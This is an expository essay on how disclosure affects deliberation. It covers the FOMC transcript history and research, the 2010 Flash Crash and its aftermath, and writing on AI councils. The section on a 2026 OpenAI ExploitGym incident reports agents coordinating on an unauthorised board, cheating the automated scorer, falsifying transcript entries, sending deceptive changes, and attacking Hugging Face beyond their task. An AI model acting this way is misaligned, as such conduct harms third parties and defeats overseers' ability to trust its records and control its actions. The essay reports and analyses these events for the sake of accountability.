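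These transcripts make the FOMC the best-measured case of closed debate. Its disclosure rule changed suddenly, for reasons unrelated to how well members debated. Researchers can read nearly every word from before the change, when most members thought nobody ever would, and from after it.

### How the transcripts survived

Until 1976 the Fed published a detailed account of each meeting after five years. *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016), a history written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, explains why it stopped. A law student had sued for quicker access, and the chairman, Arthur Burns, feared further lawsuits. He persuaded the committee to abolish the account but suspected that the Fed might one day have to bring it back, so he told the staff to keep the transcripts they typed from tape recordings when preparing the minutes. The staff recorded over the tapes at later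 meetings.

Nobody withdrew his instruction. Stephen Axilrod, the senior staff member for monetary policy until 1986, tried to get someone to authorise destroying the transcripts, but nobody would after the scandal over President Nixon's tapes. The transcripts ended up in four locked file drawers near the chairman's office.

In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, a Texas congressman who chaired the House Banking Committee and had long criticised the Fed, asked the FOMC's members what records of their meetings they knew of. While preparing his answer, the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, told his colleagues on a conference call on 15 October that the staff held transcripts going back more than ten years. Ed Boehne, president of the Philadelphia Fed, replied that the rules were not the ones people had relied on for roughly fifteen years. Todd could not establish exactly who had known about the transcripts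 before then, but some governors probably had for years.

Four days later Greenspan and his colleagues testified before Gonzalez's committee. Greenspan said in his opening statement, which Todd quotes, that the staff prepared an unedited transcript and kept it under lock and key. Texas Observer (1994) was therefore wrong to report that none of the witnesses told Congress about the transcripts. But Greenspan mentioned them so briefly that hardly anyone noticed until a newsletter took up the story. Gonzalez then accused the Fed of a code of silence, and the transcripts became front-page news.

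In November the committee agreed to publish the old transcripts once they were five years old. Several members would have accepted three years. Greenspan and others chose five mainly because they thought it was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend against freedom of information requests, not because of any view about how long a debate needs protection. Governor Lawrence Lindsey objected to changing the rules for people who had spoken in confidence, which is the harm Heald expects from retroactive disclosure.

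The members could not agree on how to handle future meetings, but they kept recording because stopping would have looked like a retreat from openness. They formally extended the five-year rule to new transcripts in February 1995. The economists Hansen, McMahon and Prat think members had assumed since November 1993 that the rule would apply to them (*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, 2017).

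The wait is often longer than five years because the Fed releases a whole calendar year of transcripts at once. The 2010 transcripts appeared in January 2016, six years after the January 2010 meeting. A regional president serves a five-year term, so outsiders cannot read anything she said in meetings during that term until it is over. The transcripts from the 2008 financial crisis came out in February 2014, just after Ben Bernanke, who had chaired those meetings, left office.

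### Greenspan's warning

In 1993 Greenspan told the House Banking Committee that FOMC members tested new ideas on one another, rejected many of them, and changed their views as evidence came in. He said they could not do this if they feared their half-formed ideas would soon become public, and that the record would then become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

He was partly answering Gonzalez, who wanted the Fed to release videotapes of its meetings after about two months. Investors could have traded on such a recent debate, and politicians could have put pressure on individual members before the next one. Few investors would trade on an opinion from five years ago, but publishing it could still harm the speaker's reputation.

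On the conference call of 15 October, Greenspan sounded less worried. He told his colleagues that an account of their debates would show the public that nobody on the committee was serving private interests. We know about this remark only because the staff transcribed the call.

### Why expecting readers changes what members say

Economists use the term *career concerns* for an official's interest in what outsiders think of her ability. A good reputation may bring her a better job, or she may simply enjoy being well regarded. Hansen and colleagues use models of career concerns to predict that publication will have two opposite effects.

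The discipline effect comes from a model by the economist Bengt Holmström. Outsiders cannot observe an official's ability, so they infer it from her performance, and she works harder to improve their opinion. How much harder depends on how far new evidence would move that opinion. In the simplest version, the weight of new evidence is its share of all the evidence, old and new. Suppose outsiders have one unit of evidence about a novice and nine about a veteran. A secret meeting adds a quarter of a unit, because outsiders see only the result, and a published one adds a whole unit.

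| Official | Weight of the meeting in outsiders' opinion, if secret | Weight if published |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20% | 50% |
| Veteran | 3% | 10% |

Publication gives both of them a reason to prepare better, but it gives the novice a much stronger one.

The same concern can make a novice hide what she thinks. Suppose a new member must say whether interest rates should rise or stay the same. Everyone, including the people who will read the transcript, starts by believing there is a 60 per cent chance that a rise is right. Half of new members are experts, whose analysis is right 90 per cent of the time. The analysis of the other half is right only 50 per cent of the time. Neither she nor her readers know which kind she is. Her analysis suggests that rates should stay the same. Given that and the general view, she should now think there is a 61 per cent chance that holding rates is right,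 and her colleagues would benefit from hearing so.

Her readers cannot tell afterwards which policy would have worked better. They know only that an expert's analysis favours a rise 58 per cent of the time and a non-expert's 50 per cent. If they assume that she said what she thought, a call for a rise makes them 54 per cent confident that she is an expert, and a call for holding leaves them 46 per cent confident. She therefore calls for a rise. A veteran whom readers already considered 90 per cent likely to be an expert would have less to lose, because their confidence would be 91 per cent after a call for a rise and 88 per cent after a call for holding.

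The conclusion changes if readers can find out who was right. Their confidence in her would be 64 per cent if her advice proved correct and 17 per cent if it proved wrong, so she would do best to give her honest opinion. The conformity effect should therefore be strongest where advice is hard to judge even years later, as with interest rates. Readers of an old transcript know what the economy did but not what it would have done at a different rate.

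Prat showed in 2005 that publicity gives an adviser who does not know her own ability a stronger incentive to conform, and other economists have extended the argument to committees. Gilat Levy found the opposite in 2007 for members who know their own ability. They contradict the majority more often in public, because an unexpected opinion can look like a sign of special knowledge. Hansen and colleagues expected novices to conform, since novices are less likely to know how good they are. Hansen and colleagues also cite Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St Louis bank, who said that a young, career-minded president with a family to feed opposes the governors more moderately.

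### What changed in the meetings

The researchers began with the transcripts of all 149 regular meetings that Greenspan chaired between August 1987 and January 2006, about 5.5 million words. They studied two parts of each meeting. In the first, members described the state of the economy, usually after weeks of preparation, and Greenspan said little. In the second, he proposed a policy and the other members responded, so they improvised more and had a clear position to agree or disagree with.

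The researchers used a statistical method called topic modelling to measure what people talked about. The program searches unlabelled text for groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same speeches. One of the forty topics consists mainly of words about inflation and another of words about trade, although the researchers supplied those names themselves. The program then estimates how much of each speech belongs to each topic, so a speech might be half about inflation and a third about growth.

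Many topics reveal little about a member's views on policy. Every regional president describes business in her district, for example, whatever she wants to do about interest rates. Ellen Meade, another economist, had read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded, in 1,205 cases, whether a member supported Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate. Hansen and colleagues kept the topics that best predicted whether a member disagreed with Greenspan.

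They estimated the effect of publication using data from 1989 to 1997 on only the nineteen members who were in office when the news broke. In the policy discussion, the average member used 30 per cent more words after November 1993 but spoke 16 per cent fewer times. The average member also asked 29 per cent fewer questions and mentioned 45 per cent more numbers. Members gave longer, more technical speeches and interacted less, much as Greenspan had feared.

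Other things changed around the time publication began. The economy had recovered from a recession, which altered what there was to discuss. According to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*, the staff lightly edited the transcripts from 1994 onwards and may have removed short interruptions. The researchers therefore compared novices with veterans in the same meetings, since anything that affected everyone equally would cancel out. They measured experience as years worked in the Federal Reserve system. The table shows how much more the behaviour of novices changed than that of colleagues with twenty more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before publication.

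| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Share of time on topics about data | +24% | no clear change |
| Times the member spoke | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | no clear change | +9% |
| Similarity to the committee's average topics | −7% | +6% |
| Estimated chance of not voicing dissent | not measured | +3.5% |

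When novices discussed the economy, they brought more data and covered subjects their colleagues did not, which fits the discipline effect. When they discussed policy, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and kept closer to the topics others were discussing, which fits the conformity effect.

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, when novices and veterans should not have diverged. Almost none of the estimates were statistically significant, but the one for numbers in the economic discussion was about 48 per cent, as large as after the real change. The researchers attribute this to chance because the estimate was imprecise. They may be right, but it makes the result for the economic discussion less convincing. The increase in the policy discussion is more convincing because the same test produced a fall there.

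The direct evidence that novices hid dissent is also weak. The effect is 3.5 per cent, and it loses statistical significance when the researchers use seventy topics instead of forty, or when they use Meade's own record of who disagreed. The drop in questions is much larger and may matter more, since a member who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped trying to change anyone's mind.

### Whether novices gained influence

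If publication made novices better informed but less frank, their colleagues might have learned either more or less from them. To find out which, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence with a method based on PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. A member scores highly if her topics resemble those that influential colleagues talk about later. The researchers compared the economic discussion with the policy discussion in the same meeting, and the policy discussion in one meeting with the policy discussion in the next.

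Novices gained influence relative to veterans after November 1993. Their influence on the whole committee within a meeting rose by 2 to 7 per cent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity, and their influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 2 to 12 per cent. The researchers concluded that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect. In a summary of an earlier version, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2014) wrote that publication seemed to bring more information into the meeting, although it made the debate more sterile.

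On this view Greenspan predicted the change in tone correctly but overestimated the harm. It also weakens Kogelmann's argument against delayed transcripts.

However, the score does not show that anyone persuaded anyone. If a novice follows Greenspan in one meeting and Greenspan keeps talking about the same things, the novice will also resemble him in the next, and the measure would count this as influence. Novices became more similar to their colleagues in the policy discussion, so conformity could account for part of the gain between meetings. This is less of a concern for the comparison within a meeting, because novices became less like the others in the economic discussion. But the rise in their influence on Greenspan within a meeting was statistically significant on only one of the three measures of similarity, and only at a lenient threshold.

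Greenspan's reaction matters most, because the FOMC worked rather like a group of advisers around him. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the chair's preferred change in interest rates has historically carried over almost one for one into the committee's decision, while other members' preferences have had little effect. Novices may have influenced what Greenspan talked about without changing what he decided.

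### Dissent, and a test in the laboratory

Meade and Stasavage had already used the events of 1993 to study dissent in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They tested whether members became less willing to disagree once they knew that outsiders would read their words. Stasavage's bargaining model explains posturing, but here the worry was that members would be too agreeable. Because the formal votes were nearly always close to unanimous, they used Meade's record of what members said. They found that members voiced less disagreement with the chair after the change.

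Hansen and colleagues object that comparing earlier years with later ones cannot separate the effect of publication from everything else that changed. Several theories also predict the same decline in dissent. Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes point out that another team used the same data to support a different model of why members dissent less.

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, used a laboratory experiment to control what each person knew. They recruited 132 students in Zurich and put them in groups of three, each with two voters and an observer. A computer chose a blue jar or a red one, and the voters had to decide which it was. A quarter of the time a voter was well informed and received a ball of the same colour as the jar. Otherwise she was poorly informed and received a ball that matched the jar only 55 per cent of the time. The voters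 could tell each other their colours, chatted for ninety seconds and then voted. The group chose red only if both voted for it. The observer then estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed, and the voters' pay depended entirely on that estimate.

The groups played under three rules, and the table shows how often they chose the wrong jar.

| What the observer could see | Errors when the jar was blue | Errors when the jar was red | All errors |
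|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's decision | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| The decision and each person's vote | 16% | 46% | 31% |
| Votes, messages and chat | 16% | 51% | 33% |

Publicity did the most damage when a poorly informed voter held a blue ball and a well-informed voter held a red one. The first voter should have changed her mind, and these pairs never made a mistake when the observer saw only the group's decision. But a well-informed voter has no reason to change her mind, so anyone who does so in front of the observer reveals that she is poorly informed. When the jar was red and the observer could see everything, these pairs chose wrongly 45 per cent of the time.

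Publicity reduced errors when the jar was blue, because blue was the default when voters refused to budge. An institution that mainly wants to avoid changing course by mistake might therefore prefer public votes. Fehrler and Hughes had expected publishing only the votes to do no harm, since voters could still talk freely in private, but it produced nearly as many errors as publishing everything.

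The students clung to their first opinions, whereas novices at the Fed seem to have conformed to their colleagues. The students' behaviour is closer to what Madison feared from public debate. Both kinds of behaviour deprive a group of information that some of its members have.

The experiment also differs from the Fed in ways that make publicity look worse. The observer followed the students' chat live, not after a five-year delay. The computer gave the students their information, so they could not prepare and the discipline effect could not appear. The results are therefore better evidence of the harm publicity does than of whether that harm outweighs the benefit.

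### What the transcripts cannot settle

Nobody has shown that the Fed made better or worse decisions because of publication. Hansen and colleagues say that their results do not imply an improvement in monetary policy. To measure the effect, researchers would have to know the right interest rate at each meeting, which economists still dispute decades later.

The transcripts also leave out private conversations. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which policy he was leaning towards. If members settled more in private after 1993, that would also have made the meetings more scripted. Hansen and colleagues found that their main results became stronger when they dropped the governors, who worked in the same buildings as Greenspan, and kept only the regional presidents. His visits are therefore unlikely to have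 produced the results, but presidents could still have discussed policy privately with colleagues by telephone.

All the evidence from real meetings comes from one institution under one unusually dominant chairman. In 1994 the Fed also began to announce its decisions right after meetings instead of weeks later, so members were adjusting to more than one kind of openness. And since the Fed has used only one delay, its experience cannot show whether members would behave differently if they expected publication after one year or ten.

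In theory a longer delay should weaken both effects, because people care less about distant rewards and embarrassments. If members valued a reputation 10 per cent less for every year they had to wait for it, publication after five years would matter 59 per cent as much to them as immediate publication, and publication after eight years would matter 43 per cent as much.

### What other central banks chose

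By 2017 the Bank of England and the European Central Bank had also become more open, but neither had copied the American rule.

| Central bank | Account of the meeting | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve | Statement after the meeting and minutes weeks later | Whole meeting, after five years |
| Bank of England | Minutes | Second day only, after eight years |
| European Central Bank | Press conference, and written accounts since 2015 | None |

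The Bank of England asked Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, to review its disclosure rules, and he reported in 2014. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee met for two days each month. Members debated freely on the first day and usually read prepared statements on the second. In August 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day but not the first.

Hansen and colleagues approve of this division. The prospect of publication should make members prepare better statements for the second day, and it can do little harm to a discussion in which everyone has already decided what to say. The division also comes close to what Mansbridge recommends for elected representatives. However, researchers will learn much less about how members reached their positions from London than from Washington, because the exchanges that shape those positions take place mostly on the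 first day. Researchers also cannot repeat the American comparison unless a record of the first day survives.

The European Central Bank had been the most secretive of the three. Its president explained decisions at a press conference, but the minutes of meetings before 2015 stay closed for thirty years. Mario Draghi, its president, said in 2013 that it would be wise to tell the public more about the reasons for decisions, and in 2015 the bank began to publish written accounts that summarise the arguments without saying who made them. The heads of the national central banks sit on its governing council, and a named record could expose them to criticism at home for putting the whole currency area first. Without names, members have less reason to conform to protect their reputations, but they also get little individual credit for preparing well.

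## Fast automated systems reconstructed after the event

Researchers needed more than twenty years to measure how publication affected the Federal Reserve's debates, although the members spoke at an ordinary pace. With fast automated systems, people usually have to work out what happened from records afterwards. In 2010 the US stock market crashed and recovered within about half an hour, with computer programs doing much of the trading. In 2026 AI agents that were supposed to work alone found one another on an unauthorised message board and broke into another company's servers. Detailed investigations of both events give some idea of how far records can replace watching as things happen.

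### Half an hour on 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, partly because investors were worried about Greek government debt. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. E-minis are futures contracts, traded in Chicago, that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this used up the order.

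Selling 9 per cent of trading volume could swamp the market, despite looking cautious, because a busy market does not always contain many people who want to buy. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume rises to 50,000, the program sells 4,500, although no new buyer has arrived.

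The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the US futures and share regulators, describes something like this. The first buyers were largely high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within thousandths or millionths of a second. These firms rarely hold anything for long, so they soon began to sell as well. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) cites estimates that such firms account for roughly 55 per cent of US share trading.

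| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.32 pm | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2.41 to 2.44 | The price of the E-mini falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2.45:13 to 2.45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but end up with only about 200 more than they started with |
| 2.45:28 | The Chicago exchange's system automatically stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
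| 2.45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| About 2.52 | The program finishes selling in a rising market |
| 3.00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fall spread from futures to shares. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of thirty large companies was down 998.5 points, or about 9 per cent. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares all day had withdrawn, so some orders were filled at the only prices left. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. In twenty minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of moments before.

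That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel those trades. Someone who had sold at a 70 per cent loss got the shares back, while someone who had sold at a 50 per cent loss did not. Markets can reverse decisions more easily than most institutions, but even here the cutoff was arbitrary, and most of the people who had lost money did not have their trades cancelled.

### Five months to explain half an hour

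The CFTC and SEC published their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after the crash, according to the *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010). The agencies warned that further data might substantially alter these findings. Their full report, 104 pages long, is dated 30 September, so they took about five days for each minute of the event.

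Share trading took longer to reconstruct than futures trading. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, which could identify the account behind every trade. Share trading was spread over about a dozen exchanges and many private venues, each with its own records, and investigators had to fit these together before they could say who had sold first.

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, disputed the report the next day, saying that its markets had worked properly and that the 75,000 contracts were genuine hedging. It pointed out that the fund company had sold more than half of them while prices were rising. Both accounts fit the same records, but they differ over whether a sale that makes up less than a tenth of the trading can cause a crash.

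Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), used records that identify the account behind each E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. This counts against the idea that their programs responded with panic selling, but programs that trade as usual in a collapsing market may still make the collapse worse.

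In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. On the day of the crash he placed large orders to sell E-minis that he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them, which made the market look weaker than it was. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The 2010 report had not mentioned him. His main program stopped shortly before the steepest part of the fall, so economists still disagree about how much he contributed.

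Sarao's case shows that a complete record of trades can still omit a possible cause of the crash. Most early academic work on it used only completed trades, which exclude orders that a trader withdraws. Anyone looking for his influence had to examine those withdrawn orders. Historians of the Philadelphia convention have a similar difficulty with its official journal, which leaves out the speeches.

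### A record and a forced stop

On 20 May 2010, while SEC staff were still looking for the causes of the crash, its chairman, Schapiro (2010), told a Senate committee that the SEC had been working with the exchanges to limit how far a share's price could move before trading in it paused. InvestmentNews' *Biggest loser in May 6 plunge?* describes the proposal, which would halt trading in any share that moved more than 10 per cent within five minutes. The first pauses were in place by June. Chilton, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, argued that markets trading at such speed need "deep breath mechanisms". He thought that no single factor had caused the crash, and regulators can use a pause without knowing the causes.

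In 2012 the SEC approved a stricter version. A share may not trade outside a band around its average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The SEC also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market, which had not been reached in 2010. The new thresholds stopped all US share trading four times in March 2020.

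In July 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a *consolidated audit trail*, a single database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and options, linked to the customer behind it. It had first proposed that firms report in real time, at an estimated cost of $4 billion to set up and about $2 billion a year to run. In the final rule it gave them until eight o'clock the next morning, in effect choosing delayed disclosure to regulators over a live view of the market.

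Even the cheaper version didn't begin receiving reports from brokers until June 2020, ten years after the crash. The SEC had approved a detailed plan in 2016, estimating that it would cost the industry $2.4 billion at first and $1.7 billion a year afterwards. The exchanges dismissed their first contractor in 2019. By 2024 the central database alone cost nearly $250 million a year. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring customers' names and addresses because it feared hackers could misuse them, and in July a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for dividing the cost between exchanges and brokers.

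The remedy for the 2010 crash therefore combined an audit trail with forced trading pauses. The audit trail would make it much easier to find a trader like Sarao, but investigators get the data the next morning, too late to help anyone who sold at one cent. The pauses protect such sellers but don't identify anyone. An audit trail alone would have left the market as exposed as it was in 2010.

The length of a pause determines who can use it. The pause in Chicago lasted five seconds, long enough for a program that reacts within a millisecond to act 5,000 times but hardly long enough for a person to read the price. It worked because buyers' orders could accumulate while sellers had to wait. In a five-minute pause, a trader can call a colleague and decide whether a price makes sense, but neither pause is long enough to investigate a crash.

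Stops can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Some traders could not work out what a fund was worth while shares in its basket were not trading, so the pauses probably delayed the recovery of some prices.

### A message board for agents that should have been alone

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a security test called ExploitGym. Each agent, a copy of an AI model working through a long task on a computer, had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Nobody intended the agents to communicate, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief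 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, produced with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit.

The agents that looked for help usually had impossible tasks. The designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its practice programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. An agent with such a task could pass only by cheating the automated scorer, and the same method of cheating might work for all such agents.

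The first message appeared late on 8 July, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent took over much of the organising and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to make them fail their own task. When the attack on Hugging Face gathered pace on 11 July, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then established on the board joined it. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

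### Nine days to connect the attack with its source

OpenAI's staff had come across earlier message boards several times, as OpenAI sets out in its own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents in training begin to find and answer one another's notes |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a board in use during an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advise that the run need not stop |
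| 4 to 6 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI replaces the affected system |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up new boards |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
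| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

OpenAI's report says that in early July the boards' significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Speed was therefore a smaller obstacle here than in the crash. No trader could have understood the events of 2.45 pm in time to act, but the agents took more than two days to get from the first message to the attack. The board was a live record, and someone reading it on 10 July could have stopped the run, but nobody with the authority to act on it was reading it. Pozen's distinction between deep and shallow secrets is hard to apply here, because some staff knew that such boards existed but the people in charge did not know that they mattered.

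OpenAI's detection did not end the attack either. Most of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, a week before OpenAI understood what had happened.

### What the investigators could read

METR's investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which contain each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote before taking them. Historians have far less for most human committees. For example, nobody recorded what the cardinals of 1549 were thinking when they changed their votes.

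The main difficulty was the amount of material. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files would need about twenty-two working days. The transcripts were often many millions of tokens (words and word fragments) long. Even if each were only a million tokens, at three-quarters of a word per token, one person reading full time would need more than thirty years to read them. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all.

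They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI supplied free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only partly check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had sent Hugging Face a malicious change with an innocent description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

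The readers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no lying but says it might have missed some. It is less confident in its conclusions than it would be about a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand, but says it could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

The record also had gaps:

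- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. METR estimated them and checked its method against twenty exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- Computer resets had erased parts of many transcripts, and some agents had communicated elsewhere. METR thinks it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.
- About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, so that the record showed one action in place of another. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests, and it could not exclude subtler ones.
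- OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained enough control of the system to alter it. METR thinks this unlikely to have happened.

A secretary who loses papers leaves a record that is incomplete but not false. When the people or systems under investigation can write to the record, investigators also have to ask whether what survives is true. In every case METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer. They had no evident interest in misleading historians, but the falsified entries would have misled them too.

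### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

An investigator can only infer an agent's motive from the goals in its messages and written reasoning. In late July Fortune (2026) reported a simple first explanation, that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

METR reached a different conclusion a month later. Many agents already had a way to get the right answer. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the Redwood investigator, Greenblatt (2026), says they had developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained through the specified flaw. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.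 OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so they could have submitted the answer on the first night.

OpenAI's report, published the same day, says agents inferred that Hugging Face might host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks. The two accounts are compatible, since hundreds of agents may have had different motives, and the agent that did most of the organising had a further hope that METR could not explain. But the accounts suggest different remedies. A company worried about stolen answers would guard them, while one worried about agents studying their examiner would have to think about how it trains its agents.

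Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that corrections to the public account are not a failure if they are dated, because readers can then see what each organisation knew and when. The revision of the motive supports his argument. It also shows the danger of judging quickly, since anyone who held OpenAI to account in July would have asked about the wrong motive.

### Investigators who came by invitation

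The SEC and CFTC could demand records from the firms they regulate, whereas METR had only what OpenAI agreed to provide. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, although it saw only one transcript from before 7 July. METR's remit excluded the boards in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's response.

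OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. It praises OpenAI's openness, and the company invited the investigators back twice with more data. But METR admits that it did not want to discourage other companies from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some of its wording decisions. A parliamentary committee would have the same problem if it softened its report so that ministers would agree to appear again.

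A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blames OpenAI for the investigation's terms. They want investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry, including into how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

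As a precaution, OpenAI had by 25 July shut down the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents and locked away its files, so METR could not question the model or rerun it to test explanations of its behaviour. A new copy would not have remembered the attack, but investigators could have put it in the same situation, with the scorer's rules made clear, to see whether it still joined in. A forum that penalises a human official can still call him as a witness.

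### What carries over to a council

Neither the traders nor the agents were an assembly, because no one had given them authority to decide for others and they owed no one an explanation. The traders were not deliberating either, since each program followed its own rule and nobody decided to cause the crash. An official council could have a fixed membership, a duty to give reasons, and a record that its members cannot edit, which are among the conditions for holding it to account later.

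A council of a few dozen fast members that argued for one afternoon might still leave as much text as the 1,200 agents did, so its overseers would need AI readers too. They would have to ask who built those readers and whether the readers resembled the members. The delay would also matter more than it did in July. Hugging Face ended its part of the incident by cutting the agents off, but the people a council governs could not disconnect themselves during a six-week inquiry.

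Other records may be less candid than the ones METR read. METR learned about motive mainly from reasoning in which agents described their cheating quite openly. The agents tried to disguise their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and one wrote that its thoughts were not necessarily logged. Members of a council who knew that every line would be published might write as the Fed's novices spoke after 1993, with more figures and fewer doubts.

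## Councils of AI or emulated officials

Several writers have asked what would happen if minds at least as fast as the agents that attacked Hugging Face governed. Much of this work is speculative, because nobody has emulated a human brain and the plans for putting AI systems into parliaments and courts are still rough.

### Who has written about fast government

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) supposes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run working models of them on computers, and he uses standard economics to work out what kind of society would follow. The cost of running an emulation would be roughly proportional to its speed, so it could think faster if somebody paid for more hardware. Hanson's best estimate of the usual speed, given on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, is roughly 1,000 times human speed. He expects managers and rulers to run faster than the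 people under them. He also thinks that strong central rule would be more workable than it is now, partly because rulers could put short-lived copies in posts that require trust.

Hanson thinks giving every emulation one vote would work badly, presumably because voters could copy themselves. Weighting votes by speed seems feasible to him, but someone would have to monitor voters intrusively. If humans voted under the same rule, 100,000 emulations running at a thousand times human speed would have as many votes as 100 million people. Humans could then lose control of a fast council even if it answered faithfully to its electorate.

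In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raise a related worry that artificial minds might have far stronger claims to resources and influence than any human has. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), they add that human norms will not always suit minds that may differ so much from human ones.

Other writers start from the algorithms that governments already use. Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, argues that rule by algorithm threatens the legitimacy of public decisions because it limits people's opportunities to take part in them. He doubts that either resisting or accommodating such systems would work without sacrificing other things people value about collective decisions. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only by causing duties and rights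 to go unmet, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties. This reply is weaker when applied to a council, because the law that creates the council can also require it to explain its decisions.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that anyone who governs has that obligation. He holds that citizens must be able to tell whether those in power have a right to it and are using it properly. In one of his examples, a town's computer picks a hundred litter constables at random, tells only them, and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. She cannot check his claim to be a constable, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority.

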